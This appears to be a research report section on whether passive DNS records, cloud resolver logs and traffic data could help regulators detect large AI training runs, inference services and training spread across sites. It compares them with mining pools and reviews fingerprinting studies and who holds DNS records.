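If a tenant gets the image from a public registry such as Docker Hub, its machines look up the registry's name, but so do the machines behind a vast number of websites and databases. NVIDIA's registry, nvcr.io, is more specific to work on AI chips, but anyone with a single NVIDIA chip can use it. A tenant with hundreds of machines has good reason to copy the image once into a private registry inside the cloud, after which the machines don't need to look up the public name.

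The machines next install software packages that the image lacks. They often use pip, which by default downloads from pypi.org, a site used by Python programmers everywhere. In one ByteDance job, more than 1,000 machines requested the same package at once and overloaded the server. Most finished in about six seconds, but some took up to 90. The same problem completely stopped another ByteDance job, on 252 machines. The package in that second job was internal to the company, so downloading it probably caused no lookup that an outsider could have recorded.

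Li and colleagues fixed the problem by saving the installed files after a job's first start and reusing them at every restart. Together with their other changes, this halved the start-up time. So engineers have a commercial reason to remove repeated downloads, and any DNS lookups those downloads cause, even when they have nothing to hide.

Training data may come from its publishers' websites or from Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models and datasets. Students, hobbyists and companies of every size use that site too. The cluster also doesn't have to download the data from these sites itself, because one cheap machine can fetch it weeks in advance and put it in the cloud's own storage for the training machines to read.

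All kinds of tenants look up the names of cloud storage services. On AWS, the full name can include a label that the tenant chose for its storage area, which might be unique to one project. But Amazon runs both the resolver that sends the query and the name servers that answer it, so an outside sensor would probably miss the lookup.

### What it contacts while it runs

During training, the machines repeatedly process a batch of data, calculate how the model should change and combine their results. These changes, called gradients, are the largest flow of data in most training runs. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, point out that each exchange can be about as large as the model itself, which is why developers put the machines close together and connect them with special high-speed links. The machines find one another through internal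 addresses or through names that the cluster's own DNS resolves. They don't need public names for this, though training spread over several sites may need one to connect them.

Seferis and Fist go further and state that a training run should normally exchange no data with the outside world. They would treat outside traffic from an apparent training job as suspicious, since it could mean that someone has split a larger run. They assume this isolation and do not measure it. The assumption is too strong if taken literally, because some developers send logs to outside services, but they are right that the computation itself needs no outside traffic.

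The job periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model from which it can resume after a failure. ByteDance keeps its checkpoints in an internal storage system. One test model's checkpoint took up 413 gigabytes, and the 11,520-chip job needed 3 minutes and 13 seconds to load its checkpoint. An outside DNS sensor would record no lookups for these transfers. A tenant on a public cloud would probably save checkpoints to the provider's storage, looking up the same kind of name as for the training data.

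Logging is the step most likely to cause regular contact with outside servers. Engineers want to see whether the model is improving and whether any chips have failed. Some run their own software for this, while others send measurements throughout the run to a hosted service such as Weights & Biases. Its domain name, api.wandb.ai, is fairly specific to machine learning, but a student training a small model on one chip looks up the same name as a laboratory using thousands.

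Remote access adds few lookups. When an engineer logs in from home, their laptop looks up the cluster's name, if it has one, but the cluster looks up nothing. The cluster's machines may also contact public servers to set their clocks or check for system updates, as almost every computer does.

A run that lasts for weeks may go through the start-up stages many times. One ByteDance job on 4,864 chips had 26 full start-ups in 21 hours, ten of them for debugging. That is an extreme case, since most large jobs in the study had between two and eight start-ups in total. Still, it shows how much activity a restart can create and how little of it may reach an outside sensor. At eight chips per machine, the job had 608 machines. If each machine looked up five public names at every start, the total would be

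608 x 5 x 26 = 79,040 lookups.

If the machines shared one cache and all finished starting up before the cached answers expired, at most 130 of these (5 x 26) would leave the resolver, the same number as for a single machine.

### Mining and training side by side

| | Pool mining | Training on one cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Is outside contact necessary? | Yes, to receive work and get paid | Not once the software and data are in place |
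| Is the name specific? | Yes, if it belongs to a mining server | Rarely, as most names also serve ordinary programmers |
| Is contact continuous? | Yes, but one lookup can open a session that lasts for hours | Only with a hosted logging service; otherwise mostly at start-up |
| Does contact grow with the computing used? | Roughly, as each mining machine usually has its own session | Start-up downloads can grow with the number of machines, but not with the length of the run |
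| Is there an outside party to question? | Yes, the pool, which credits each account for its work | Perhaps a logging service; otherwise only the cloud provider |

The last row makes a large practical difference. A mining pool shares its reward among miners according to the work each has done, so a single good match leads to a company with a record of the computing. The operator of a package site has at most a log of downloads, which does not show whether the machines then trained a model for three months or sat idle.

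### When DNS would work best

Passive DNS is most likely to detect a tenant who is in a hurry and keeps the default settings. Suppose a new company rents 360 machines. Each machine takes its image from nvcr.io, installs packages from pypi.org, downloads a starting model from Hugging Face and sends logs to Weights & Biases. The engineers restart the job several times a day. After each restart, a sensor below the resolver would record 360 machines in one account looking up the same four names within a few minutes.

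That timing would be stronger evidence than any of the names. A university class may look up all four names, but the students' machines would seldom start together. A company that renders films may start hundreds of machines at once, but those machines would have little reason to contact Hugging Face. A service that runs finished models is harder to rule out, because it can start many machines with similar software when demand rises.

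A sensor above the resolver would capture this pattern only if the machines ran their own recursive resolvers. Even then, the logging service would have far better evidence, including the customer's account, the number of machines and possibly how busy each chip was. A DNS search might therefore be most useful for showing an investigator which company to ask.

### How IoTFinder combines names

If no single name is specific enough, a combination might be. Perdisci and colleagues used this idea in IoTFinder to recognise 53 household devices, including cameras, speakers and thermostats. They recorded each device's lookups in a laboratory for several weeks and turned them into a fingerprint, which lists each name with the share of one-hour periods in which the device looked it up. Counting hours instead of individual lookups reduces the distortion from caches, because most of the names had a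 TTL below one hour.

The system then gives more weight to rare names. If N clients looked up at least one name on the researchers' list, and n of them looked up a particular name, the weight of that name is

ln(1 + N / (n + 1)).

If N is one million, a name that 999 clients looked up has a weight of 6.9, and a time server that nearly all clients looked up has a weight of 0.7.

A hypothetical camera looks up its maker's control server every hour, its maker's update server in 12 hours of the day and a time server every hour. The maker's two names each have a weight of 6.9, and the time server's name has a weight of 0.7. Multiplying the hours by the weights gives the camera's fingerprint for one day: 165.6, 82.8 and 16.8. IoTFinder calculates the same list for each client and compares it with the fingerprint using cosine similarity, which measures how alike their proportions are. A score of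 1 means identical proportions and 0 means no overlap.

| Client | Hours with control server | Hours with update server | Hours with time server | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same camera in another home | 22 | 10 | 24 | 1.00 |
| Laptop that uses the time server | 0 | 0 | 24 | 0.09 |
| Laptop whose owner also opened the update page once | 0 | 1 | 24 | 0.25 |

The client counts as a match if its score exceeds a threshold, which is never below 0.5. To limit the share of false matches, Perdisci and colleagues set each device's threshold by testing its fingerprint on tens of thousands of ordinary computers and phones. Other names that the client looks up don't affect the score, so the system can still recognise a camera that shares its address with a laptop.

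The system worked well when each device had its own address. With a limit of 0.1% on false matches, it found 50 of the 52 devices active on the test day. When the researchers mixed all the devices' lookups with those of 60 computers and phones, as if they shared one address, it found 40. The 60 computers and phones alone caused no false matches.

The system could not tell some products apart. Google Home and Google Home Mini, for example, looked up exactly the same names because they ran the same software. The system also cannot count how many identical devices share an address, which the researchers attribute to caching. The scoring adds to this problem, because doubling every number in a client's list leaves its proportions, and so its score, unchanged.

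### Does a training cluster have a fingerprint?

A training cluster is harder to fingerprint than a camera. A camera's manufacturer installs the same software on every unit, and that software usually contacts the company's servers for as long as the camera is on. An investigator can buy one and record the names it looks up. Training engineers choose their own images, packages and logging tools. Li and colleagues report that ByteDance's packages change often and can differ by chip type and even by region. A fingerprint recorded from one company's cluster may therefore not match another company's cluster, or the same company's cluster a month later.

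The weighting also depends on which group the investigator compares the cluster with. If 1% of household internet users look up huggingface.co, the name has a weight of about 4.6, and any AI developer stands out. Its weight is only 0.8 among tenants who rent AI chips if 80% of them look it up. The second comparison is the relevant one because the investigator is trying to separate a large unreported run from all the lawful AI work on the same cloud.

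A stricter method has a similar problem. *A Pipeline for DNS-Based Software Fingerprinting* (Schäfer and Meyer, 2022) describes a tool that recognises programs on a network, including the miners Easyminer and NiceHash. The rule for each program consists of a few required domain names and a minimum number of optional ones. A name can be required only if no other program in the researchers' recordings looked it up. A mining program can meet this condition by looking up its own company's servers. A training job that uses pypi.org and Hugging Face might have no required names, so its rule would rely on names it shares with other software.

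Their test also shows why the timing of the recording matters. On a small set of virtual machines, rules with at least three optional names produced no false matches. But on a machine that had run each program for only one minute, the tool missed at least five of the programs. A training cluster that makes few lookups after start-up poses the same difficulty, because a recording that begins an hour late may contain almost none of them.

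A fingerprint could still help with a narrower task, such as picking out accounts that use a particular set of AI tools, whose size could then be estimated from other evidence. Even this appears not to have been tested in published work. The closest studies recognise AI services from the size and timing of encrypted traffic. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) found that this traffic can reveal which language-model service a person is using, even if the company withholds details of the model. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) reported a similar result for AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks. Both studied the use of finished models and neither relied on DNS lookups, so they reveal little about whether DNS can expose training.

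*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the measures in eight proposals for policing AI agreements. Its categories for finding hidden computing include satellite images, power use and whistleblowers, but not DNS records. The nearest is "cyber/signals intelligence", which appears in two of the eight proposals.

As a fairly cheap first test, researchers could run the same open-source training job on one machine, then on eight and on 64, and record every lookup on both sides of the resolver. They could then compare the results with recordings from consenting tenants who rent AI chips for other work. The test would show which names the job still looks up after engineers add private registries and saved packages, and whether the simultaneous start-up of many machines is still visible above the resolver.

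## Inference services and training spread over several sites

A training cluster on one site can run for weeks with almost no outside contact. Users have to be able to reach a public inference service, however, and sites that train a model together must keep exchanging updates to it. The inference service usually leaves clear DNS records, but multi-site training adds almost no lookups, even though it moves a great deal of data.

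### Names that point into a cloud

A company that sells access to a finished model running on rented machines has to give customers somewhere to send their requests. It usually registers a name such as api.example.com and points it to an address at its cloud provider. When a customer's program looks up the name, the answer contains that address.

A search for inference services starts from the DNS answers, whereas a search for miners or training clusters starts from the cloud machines that send queries. Searching the answers suits the passive DNS collections that outsiders can get, because a sensor above the resolver records the full answer but not the client's address. An investigator can therefore take a cloud's address ranges and list the names that began pointing to them in the past month.

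A match shows that someone set up a service at that address, and roughly when. The date is approximate because the collection holds only the first lookup its sensors recorded, which may have come weeks after the launch, or weeks before if engineers tested the service under its final name. Even a rough date could help the European Commission establish when a model reached the market.

An investigator can learn little from the match about the computing behind the name. The address may belong to a load balancer, which passes requests on to other machines, and there could be one chip behind it or ten thousand. The company may have no AI chips at all and forward every request to another developer's model. The DNS answer also looks the same for a language model as for a weather service, so the investigator can tell them apart only by the wording of the name, and a name containing "api" could belong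 to either.

The number of lookups roughly indicates how many people use a service, but it is a poor guide to how much computing the service does. If 100,000 people each ask a chatbot one short question, they may cause tens of thousands of lookups even after caching, but a business customer that sends a million documents overnight through one open connection may cause only one.

### Services behind a content-delivery network

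Many companies put a content-delivery network (CDN) between their servers and their users. The CDN's machines, located in many cities, receive users' requests, answer some from stored copies and pass the rest to the company's servers. The public DNS answer then contains the CDN's address, so someone reading the DNS records can't tell where the company's servers are, although the CDN's operator knows.

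Adeniran and Mohaisen came across this when they looked up a list of ten leading mining pools, one of which was a duplicate. Of the nine distinct pools, eight led to Cloudflare and one to Amazon. They concluded that all these pools were hosted in the cloud, but a Cloudflare address shows only that Cloudflare handled traffic for the pool's website. The pool's own servers could have been in any data centre.

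A CDN can hide an inference service more completely than it can hide a mining pool. CDNs mainly carry web traffic, and mining software uses a different protocol, so a pool often needs separate DNS names for its mining servers. Customers of an inference service normally send ordinary web requests, so the whole service can sit behind the CDN.

Old records sometimes reveal the address of a service that is now behind a CDN. If the company pointed the name directly at its cloud machines for a few days before it signed up with the CDN, a passive DNS collection may still contain the original address. The investigator would then have to check that the service had not moved since.

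### Counting exposed model servers

Another way to find inference services is to connect to addresses across the internet and check which ones respond like known AI software. Hou, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, did this through FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected systems, and found 320,102 public services running one of 15 tools in April 2025. Underhill (2026), in *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%*, reports that a newer Censys count covering 43 tools rose from about 183,000 addresses in October 2025 to more than 294,000 by July 2026.

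These totals depend heavily on the method. Almost half of the services that Hou and colleagues found ran Ollama, a free program for running models on one's own machine. Three other sources count only Ollama servers: Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025); *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, which repeated an earlier search by Cisco's security team Talos; and *Silent Brothers*, a joint project of SentinelLABS and Censys.

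| Date of scan | Source | Public Ollama servers |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Hou and colleagues, using FOFA | 155,423 |
| September 2025 | Censys | 10,600 |
| September 2025 | Cisco Talos, using the search engine Shodan | 1,139 |
| 293 days of repeated scans | SentinelLABS | 175,108 |
| April 2026 | *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, using Shodan | over 25,000 |

In September 2025, two search engines gave counts of servers running the same program that differed by a factor of nine. Shodan's count rose 22-fold partly because Shodan became better at recognising Ollama. The SentinelLABS count is high because it includes every server seen at any time in 293 days. The scans found 36% of these servers only once, and about 23,000 servers produced most of the sightings. Home internet connections often change address, so the total may also include the same computer several times.

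Few of these servers are likely to belong to a large cluster. SentinelLABS found that the most common model size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. Most models were in a compressed format that uses about four bits per parameter. A 14-billion-parameter model in this format takes up about 7 gigabytes, which fits on one gaming graphics card. About a third of the servers were on the largest clouds. A professional service would normally require a login and might not reveal its software, so a scan of this kind would probably miss it.

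The broader total also includes general programming tools. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, lists 24,531 installations of Jupyter Notebook, which programmers use for many kinds of work. It lists only 6,077 installations of vLLM, which is built to serve many users at once and is therefore a more likely choice for a large service.

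The scans also found services that a DNS search would miss. More than 40% of the services used unencrypted web connections, and 39% of those, or about 50,000, had no valid domain name. Users reach these by typing in a numerical address, without any lookup. The earlier version of the study reports that over 210,000 services lacked a domain, but the later version links that figure to missing encryption details instead, so the smaller number is safer to use.

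Counting names can also overstate how much infrastructure exists. Hou and colleagues found 6,206 services under the domain nellasushi.es, all at two addresses. Cloudflare and Akamai, which both run CDNs, came second and third after Amazon in the study's ranking of hosts, so some of the hosts may only have been relaying traffic.

Scans and passive DNS work best together. A scan can find an address that runs AI software, and passive DNS can supply the names that have pointed to that address, which may help identify its owner. This would be useful because SentinelLABS could not even classify the type of network for nearly a fifth of the servers it studied.

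### Inference that stays in-house

A company that uses a model only for its own research doesn't need a public DNS name for it. Its engineers can reach the model through the company's internal DNS, and programs inside the cluster can call it directly. The same is true when the company uses one model to generate training text for another.

This hidden share of inference can be large. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes how developers train "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering. The model generates many attempts at a problem, a scoring rule grades them, and software then adjusts the model. Each adjustment can take 1,000 rounds of generating text. Much of the work in such a training run is therefore inference, but it has no outside users and adds no public name to the DNS.

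Kryś and colleagues point out that this work is easy to spread over distant machines, because the machines only have to send back the attempts and their scores. The machines also need fresh copies of the model from time to time. The earlier stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, needs far more communication between machines.

### How distant sites train one model

Developers spread training over several sites mainly to get enough electricity. Kryś and colleagues put the largest training runs of mid-2025 well above 100 megawatts, with forecasts of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030, and few places can supply that much to one customer. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres, and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5. Kryś and colleagues call such training "distributed" when one organisation coordinates it and "decentralised" when volunteers contribute machines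 without a central coordinator.

In the usual method, each site has a full copy of the model and trains it on different data. After every step, the sites exchange and average their changes so that all copies stay the same. This works badly over long distances. If a step takes 4 seconds and the exchange takes 60, the chips do useful work only 6.25% of the time.

A method called DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", makes the exchanges much rarer. One round has four stages:

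1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and trains it separately for a set number of steps, for example 500.
2. Each site calculates how far its parameters have moved from the starting values.
3. The sites average these movements.
4. A second procedure, the outer optimiser, applies the average to the starting copy, and every site continues from the result.

If one parameter starts at 1.00 and two sites move it to 0.90 and 0.96, it has fallen by 0.10 and 0.04, an average of 0.07. The simplest version of the outer optimiser therefore sets the new value to 0.93. DiLoCo also carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that this gives a much better model than plain averaging.

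With 500 steps between exchanges, the sites in the earlier example compute for 2,000 seconds and then wait for 60, so the chips are busy 97% of the time.

### Plenty of traffic, hardly any lookups

Consider a model with 100 billion parameters, each stored in two bytes. The sites exchange it every 5,000 seconds, or about every 83 minutes:

100 billion x 2 bytes = 200 gigabytes

200 gigabytes / 5,000 seconds = 40 megabytes per second

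Each site therefore sends an average of 40 megabytes per second and receives the same amount. The total depends on how often the sites exchange updates, how many sites there are and how far they compress the data:

| Arrangement | Average per site, each direction | Total in 100 days, each direction |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange every 5,000 seconds | 40 MB per second | 346 terabytes |
| Exchange after every 10-second step | 20,000 MB per second | 173,000 terabytes |
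| Every 5,000 seconds, eight sites passing data around a ring | 70 MB per second | 605 terabytes |
| Every 5,000 seconds, compressed to four bits per parameter | 10 MB per second | 86 terabytes |

The ring needs to transfer more data because each site also passes on data for the others. With n sites, the amount is multiplied by 2(n - 1)/n, which is 1 for two sites and 1.75 for eight. Compression to four bits reduces the model's quality very little. In a test by Douillard and colleagues, it raised the model's prediction error by 0.09%, while compression to two bits raised it by 32%.

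The DNS records would hardly change in any of these cases. If a site looks up its partner's name before each exchange, and exchanges are 5,000 seconds apart, it makes 1,728 lookups in a 100-day run. A machine that looks up one name every five minutes makes more than that in a week. If the connection stays open, one lookup may be enough for the whole run. If the engineers enter a numerical address in the settings, the site makes no lookups. A model ten times as large would need ten times the traffic but no extra lookups.

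A cloud provider would have a better chance of noticing the run, because its records of traffic volume would show about 3.5 terabytes a day leaving each site. That is a lot for a training job, but a backup service or a video company can easily send as much. The timing might help distinguish them. In basic DiLoCo, a site with a link of 10 gigabits per second would send its 200 gigabytes in 160 seconds and then almost nothing for 80 minutes. A later version sends one part of the model at a time so that it doesn't need such a fast link, and this also smooths out the bursts.

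Even a few lookups could link the sites if machines in different clouds all looked up the same rare name. But passive DNS collections contain so many rare names that an investigator would need another reason to pick out this one.

Volunteer projects are easier to find because, like mining pools, they publish a name or an address so that strangers can join. An investigator would hardly need DNS records to find such a project, though the records might show that machines in a particular cloud had taken part. Who would have to report the training run is less clear. Kryś and colleagues warn that a network without a central coordinator could leave no obvious person or company to hold responsible, although no project had become fully decentralised when they wrote.

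### Could a reportable run be spread out?

Published runs have grown quickly but remain below the reporting thresholds. *OpenDiLoCo* (2024) described training across three countries on two continents, with the chips busy 90 to 95% of the time. INTELLECT-1, a later model with about 10 billion parameters, exchanged updates over the internet every 38 minutes. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. The training finished more than 20 times faster than it would have with conventional methods.

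*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) identifies Covenant-72B as the largest published run of this type. That run used 4.8 x 10^23 FLOP, about a twentieth of the EU's notification threshold.

Rahman built a simulator to estimate whether a developer could go much further using only small sites and household-speed internet connections. In the simulation, distributed training could pass every existing threshold, but at a higher price. Reaching 10^25 FLOP would cost $31 million in hardware, about three times as much as in a single cluster. Reaching 10^26 FLOP would cost $3.8 billion, and the model would be only as good as one from a well-designed centralized run of about 2 x 10^25 FLOP.

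These figures are uncertain because the experiments behind the simulator's main efficiency estimates used models of at most 16 billion parameters and no more than 16 copies. Rahman extends the results to as many as 250 times more copies, and considers the general finding robust but the exact values doubtful above 10^26 FLOP. The scenario also assumes that governments require even small clusters to be registered, as one proposed treaty would. The EU has no such rule, so a developer there could stay off a register without using small sites, but would still have to notify the Commission of a training run split across sites.

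Kryś and colleagues are less certain how far distributed training will go. They doubt that it will overturn the advantage of companies with the most chips, because it changes where the chips can be but not how many a model needs. But they expect it to make compute structuring much easier. Cloud providers might detect a split run from how much data it exchanges and with which addresses, but this would be hard unless they shared information with one another. Kryś and colleagues add that work on customer identity checks and workload monitoring is moving too slowly.

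Rahman is more pessimistic about traffic monitoring and expects determined developers to evade it. Part of the disagreement comes from who does the monitoring. Rahman imagines a government searching all internet traffic for a developer who owns the hardware and whose small sites each need less than 40 megabits per second. That is under an eighth of the rate in the 100-billion-parameter example and less than the average American household connection can upload. A cloud provider has much less traffic to search, because it knows which tenants rent AI chips and can check where those tenants send data. Neither the government nor the cloud provider has much reason to rely on DNS records, which reveal even less about the exchange than traffic volumes do.

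Ansari also thinks the trend is bad for any rule that depends on spotting whole clusters, and warns that large training runs could become physically hard to detect within a decade. Ansari cites Mueller, who is even more sceptical and argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require controlling all such infrastructure.

Rahman recommends tracking chips, rewarding whistleblowers, inspecting suspected sites and limiting the computing power and memory that anyone can hold without registering. Chip tracking could work particularly well against distributed training, because a run spread over many sites wastes some computing power and the developer has to obtain more chips than a single cluster would need.

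## Getting the records: who holds them, what they show and who may ask

Five kinds of organisation record DNS lookups, and an investigator has to get the records from them. Each receives a different part of the same lookup. The table shows what each could learn when a rented machine looks up a name.

| Holder | What its records identify | How long it keeps them | Which of a cloud's lookups it misses |
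|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider's own resolver | The tenant's account, the machine and its address | At Amazon, as long as the customer chooses | Those sent to other resolvers, and repeats answered from a cache; no published share |
| Public resolver | The sender's public address, in full (Google) or shortened (Cloudflare) | Addresses for one or two days, some anonymised data permanently | All those sent to other resolvers, probably the great majority |
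| Internet provider | Its own subscribers and their addresses | Varies by company and country | Nearly all |
| Commercial passive DNS database | Only the name and the answer | Many years | All those at resolvers without a sensor, and often more than 80% at resolvers with one |
| Operator of an authoritative server | Usually the resolver's address | Varies by operator | All lookups of other operators' names, and repeats answered from a cache |

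### The cloud provider's resolver

According to AWS's *Values that appear in VPC Resolver query logs*, each entry in Amazon's version of these records contains the customer's account number, the private network, the time, the name looked up, the answer, the machine's address and its instance ID, which identifies one rented machine. An investigator could use these logs to list every machine in an account that looked up a given name.

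On both AWS and Google Cloud, the customer decides whether to log DNS queries, and a tenant who wants to hide a training run is unlikely to switch logging on. AWS introduced its logging feature in August 2020 (AWS, *Amazon Route 53 Resolver Now Supports VPC DNS Query Logging*, 2020) and sends the logs to storage that the customer chooses (AWS, *Resolver query logging*, 2025).

Amazon can still read the queries without these logs. AWS's *GuardDuty foundational data sources* explains that once a customer enables the security service GuardDuty, it receives the resolver's queries and answers through a separate stream, whatever the customer's logging settings. GuardDuty extracts what it needs and discards the rest. Amazon could therefore probably produce a record for each machine on the default resolver if a law required one, but it could not recover queries it had already discarded.

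The customer's logs also leave out some lookups, those that the resolver answers from its cache. In AWS's example, a machine looks up the same name twice before the stored answer expires, and the log contains only the first lookup. This matters little for finding out whether a machine used a service, but it prevents an accurate measure of how often. It could also lower a count of machines. If 360 machines start together and each has its own cache, the log should contain 360 entries for each name, but it may contain fewer if some of them share a cache.

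The gap is larger when a tenant uses a different resolver, because GuardDuty then receives no queries from this source. Nobody appears to have published the share of cloud lookups that bypass the provider's resolver. *Cross Layer Attacks and How to Use Them* (2020) has the nearest figure, which is for mail servers. The researchers sent messages that prompted each server to look up a name they controlled, then noted which resolver sent the query. Between 24% and 37% of the servers used a public resolver, depending on how popular their domains were. Mail servers are at best a rough stand-in for cloud tenants, because many of them are outside the large clouds, where the provider's resolver is the default.

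Amazon can detect some lookups that bypass its own resolver. AWS's *Amazon GuardDuty Adds Three New Threat Detections* (2023) describes alerts for machines that begin to use an unusual outside resolver or encrypted DNS. GuardDuty first builds a baseline of the customer's normal activity, so a cluster that has used an outside resolver since its first day might not trigger an alert. An alert also shows only that the lookups went elsewhere, not which names the machine looked up.

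### Public resolvers

A tenant can point its machines to a free resolver such as Google Public DNS or Cloudflare's 1.1.1.1. The resolver's operator then receives the full domain name being looked up and the sender's public IP address. It doesn't know which tenant was renting that address unless it also runs the cloud.

Google's *Your Privacy* describes two sets of logs. The temporary set pairs each query with the sender's full address, and Google deletes it within 24 to 48 hours unless it needs the data longer to deal with security problems or abuse. The permanent set is a sample that replaces the address with a city or region but keeps the name looked up, the time and the number of the sender's network. If a query came from a machine rented from Amazon, the permanent log could show that someone on Amazon's network in northern Virginia looked up a certain name one morning in March. That would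 identify the cloud but not the tenant. Because the log is a sample, a missing entry is only weak evidence that no query was made.

Cloudflare keeps less. In *1.1.1.1 Public DNS Resolver*, it promises to remove the last of the four numbers in an ordinary internet address, which leaves 256 possible senders, and to delete the shortened address within 25 hours. It may keep some totals indefinitely, including how often users in each region requested a name and when the first request arrived. It also samples at most 0.05% of its network traffic, with full addresses, to fix faults and fend off attacks. According to Cloudflare's *Our ongoing commitment to privacy* (2026), a large accounting firm examined the privacy promises and found that the company had kept them.

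These periods are much shorter than a 100-day training run. A regulator that hears a rumour about a run months after it ended cannot get the addresses from either company. It would have to ask while the run was still going, and by then the machines might have finished most of their lookups.

### Internet providers

An internet provider's resolver receives its subscribers' IP addresses, and the provider knows who pays for each connection. Perdisci and colleagues used this kind of data to recognise household devices. It is nearly useless for searching public clouds, because rented machines rarely use an internet provider's resolver.

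These companies miss many DNS lookups even from their own subscribers. *Who Resolves Your DNS?* (Thiagarajan and Bustamante, 2026) found that the client and its resolver belonged to different networks in at least 39.8% of 16,636 observations from October 2025. Most of those clients were in home and office networks.

An internet provider might record the people behind a cluster more easily than the cluster itself. An engineer who works from home may look up the name of the cluster's login server every morning. But to find that engineer, an investigator would need to know the server's name or search the lookups of many households. How long the provider keeps these records depends on its policy and on national law. Cloudflare says some internet providers log queries and sell data about their customers, though it has a commercial interest in saying so.

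### Commercial passive DNS databases

The records that outsiders can most easily buy contain the least information about who sent the DNS queries. One of the best-known collections is DNSDB, which Farsight Security built and DomainTools now sells. Farsight Security's *Farsight DNSDB* (2021) explains that the company chose to record traffic between resolvers and authoritative servers so that it would never learn who made a query, the order of a user's queries, or how many users behind one resolver made the same query.

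In *How Ready Is DNS for an IPv6-Only World?*, Streibelt, Sattler and colleagues (2023) list the fields in the monthly files they received: the name, the record type, the part of the DNS that supplied the answer, the answer itself, the number of times the sensors recorded it, and the first and last times they did so. No field identifies who sent the query. Anyone repeating Adeniran and Mohaisen's search with these files could compare only the addresses in the answers with the list of cloud addresses.

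The database is much better for finding inference services, where the answers matter. DomainTools' *DNSDB Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2022) gives the example of an address at the University of Oregon. The address's official label named the university's main website, which had moved, but a search of six months of passive DNS returned eight other names that did point to the address. The database's records go back to June 2010.

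Two estimates of the database's coverage are high, but both count domains, not lookups. Streibelt and colleagues compared the database with the official lists of registered domains in more than 1,100 parts of the DNS and found that it had contained over 99% of those domains since May 2021. *MANTIS* (2025), a study of how to detect malicious domains, puts the figure for passive DNS at around 90%. A domain enters the database as soon as one sensor records one lookup, so the database could contain every domain that a training cluster uses and still have missed all of the cluster's own lookups.

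A simple example shows how different the two measures are. *Enhanced Performance and Privacy via Resolver-Less DNS* (2019) cites reports that resolvers answer more than 80% of queries from their caches. If sensors stood at resolvers handling a tenth of a cloud's lookups, and caches answered 80% of them, the database would record only

0.1 x 0.2 = 0.02, or 2% of that cloud's lookups.

The one-tenth is an assumption, and nobody outside DomainTools can replace it with a real figure. The company has more than 400 sensors but does not disclose who runs them or where they are. An investigator can't tell whether any sensor captures the queries sent by the resolver that a suspected tenant uses, so can't conclude anything from a missing record.

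### Operators of authoritative servers

The operator of an authoritative server receives queries from all over the world, but only for the names it serves. The company that runs the servers for wandb.ai can log every uncached lookup of api.wandb.ai, but no lookups of pypi.org. Operators near the top of the DNS hierarchy receive queries for a wider range of names. Moura and colleagues found that in April 2020, Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Facebook and Cloudflare together sent more than 30% of the queries that reached .nl, and a similar share of those that reached .nz. They sent only 8.7% of the queries that reached one of the DNS root servers.

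The address in these logs is usually a resolver's, and it often differs from the resolver address that the client contacted. Thiagarajan and Bustamante tested this with RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measuring devices run by volunteers. Each device looked up a name under a domain that the researchers controlled, and their server replied with the address the query came from. When the device's resolver had a public address, the query came from a different address in 91.7% of cases. For about 40% of device-resolver pairs, queries came from several addresses.

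A different address does not prove that a second company handled the query, because one resolver can have many addresses. The devices are mostly in homes and offices, so the percentages do not apply directly to clouds. But they show why an investigator can't expect to find a public resolver's users by searching an authoritative server's log for the resolver's well-known address.

### What hides a lookup, and from whom

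Tenants often give their machines private addresses and send all outside traffic through a gateway, which replaces each machine's address with its own. If 360 machines share a gateway and use Google's resolver, Google receives all their queries from one address and can't tell from it how many machines there are. Similarly, if the tenant runs its own resolver behind the gateway, authoritative servers receive its queries from the gateway's address. The cloud provider knows the private addresses and which account they belong to, so it can still trace queries sent to its default resolver to individual machines.

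A resolver inside the tenant's network can hide how many machines made lookups. Wicinski notes that resolvers sometimes forward queries to a bigger resolver with a larger cache. If a cluster sends all its queries to one machine, which forwards them to Amazon, Amazon's log records that machine's ID every time. The log still shows the right account.

Client-subnet information gives the authoritative server part of the client's address, so that the server can direct the client to a nearby machine. *Client Subnet in DNS Queries* (Contavalli, van der Gaast and colleagues, 2016) recommends sending no more than the first three of the four numbers in an IPv4 address, and acknowledges that the extension has privacy shortcomings. That leaves a block of 256 addresses, which on a public cloud could belong to dozens of tenants.

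Few queries include client-subnet information. *Evaluating DNS Resiliency and Responsiveness with Truncation, Fragmentation & DoTCP Fallback* (2023) found it in 14% of the queries that Google's resolver sent to authoritative servers over IPv4 and 13% of those sent over IPv6. Across all public resolvers, the figure was below 2%. Amazon's default resolver does not send this information, so only Amazon tenants who have chosen an outside resolver or set up their own could appear in this data.

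Encrypted DNS, mainly DNS over HTTPS and DNS over TLS, hides the names a client looks up from anyone recording traffic between the client and its resolver, though they can still tell that the client is talking to a resolver. The resolver has to decrypt each query to answer it, so its operator can still log the name, and Google's logs do include encrypted queries. The encryption also doesn't cover the queries that the resolver itself sends to authoritative servers.

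Of all the record holders, the cloud provider therefore loses the most from encryption, but only when the tenant uses an outside resolver. The provider could in principle read unencrypted lookups to that resolver as they cross its network. Encryption prevents this, although the provider can still record the machine's other traffic. Farsight Security, writing about DNS privacy in general, also says that encrypting lookups does not conceal the connections that follow them.

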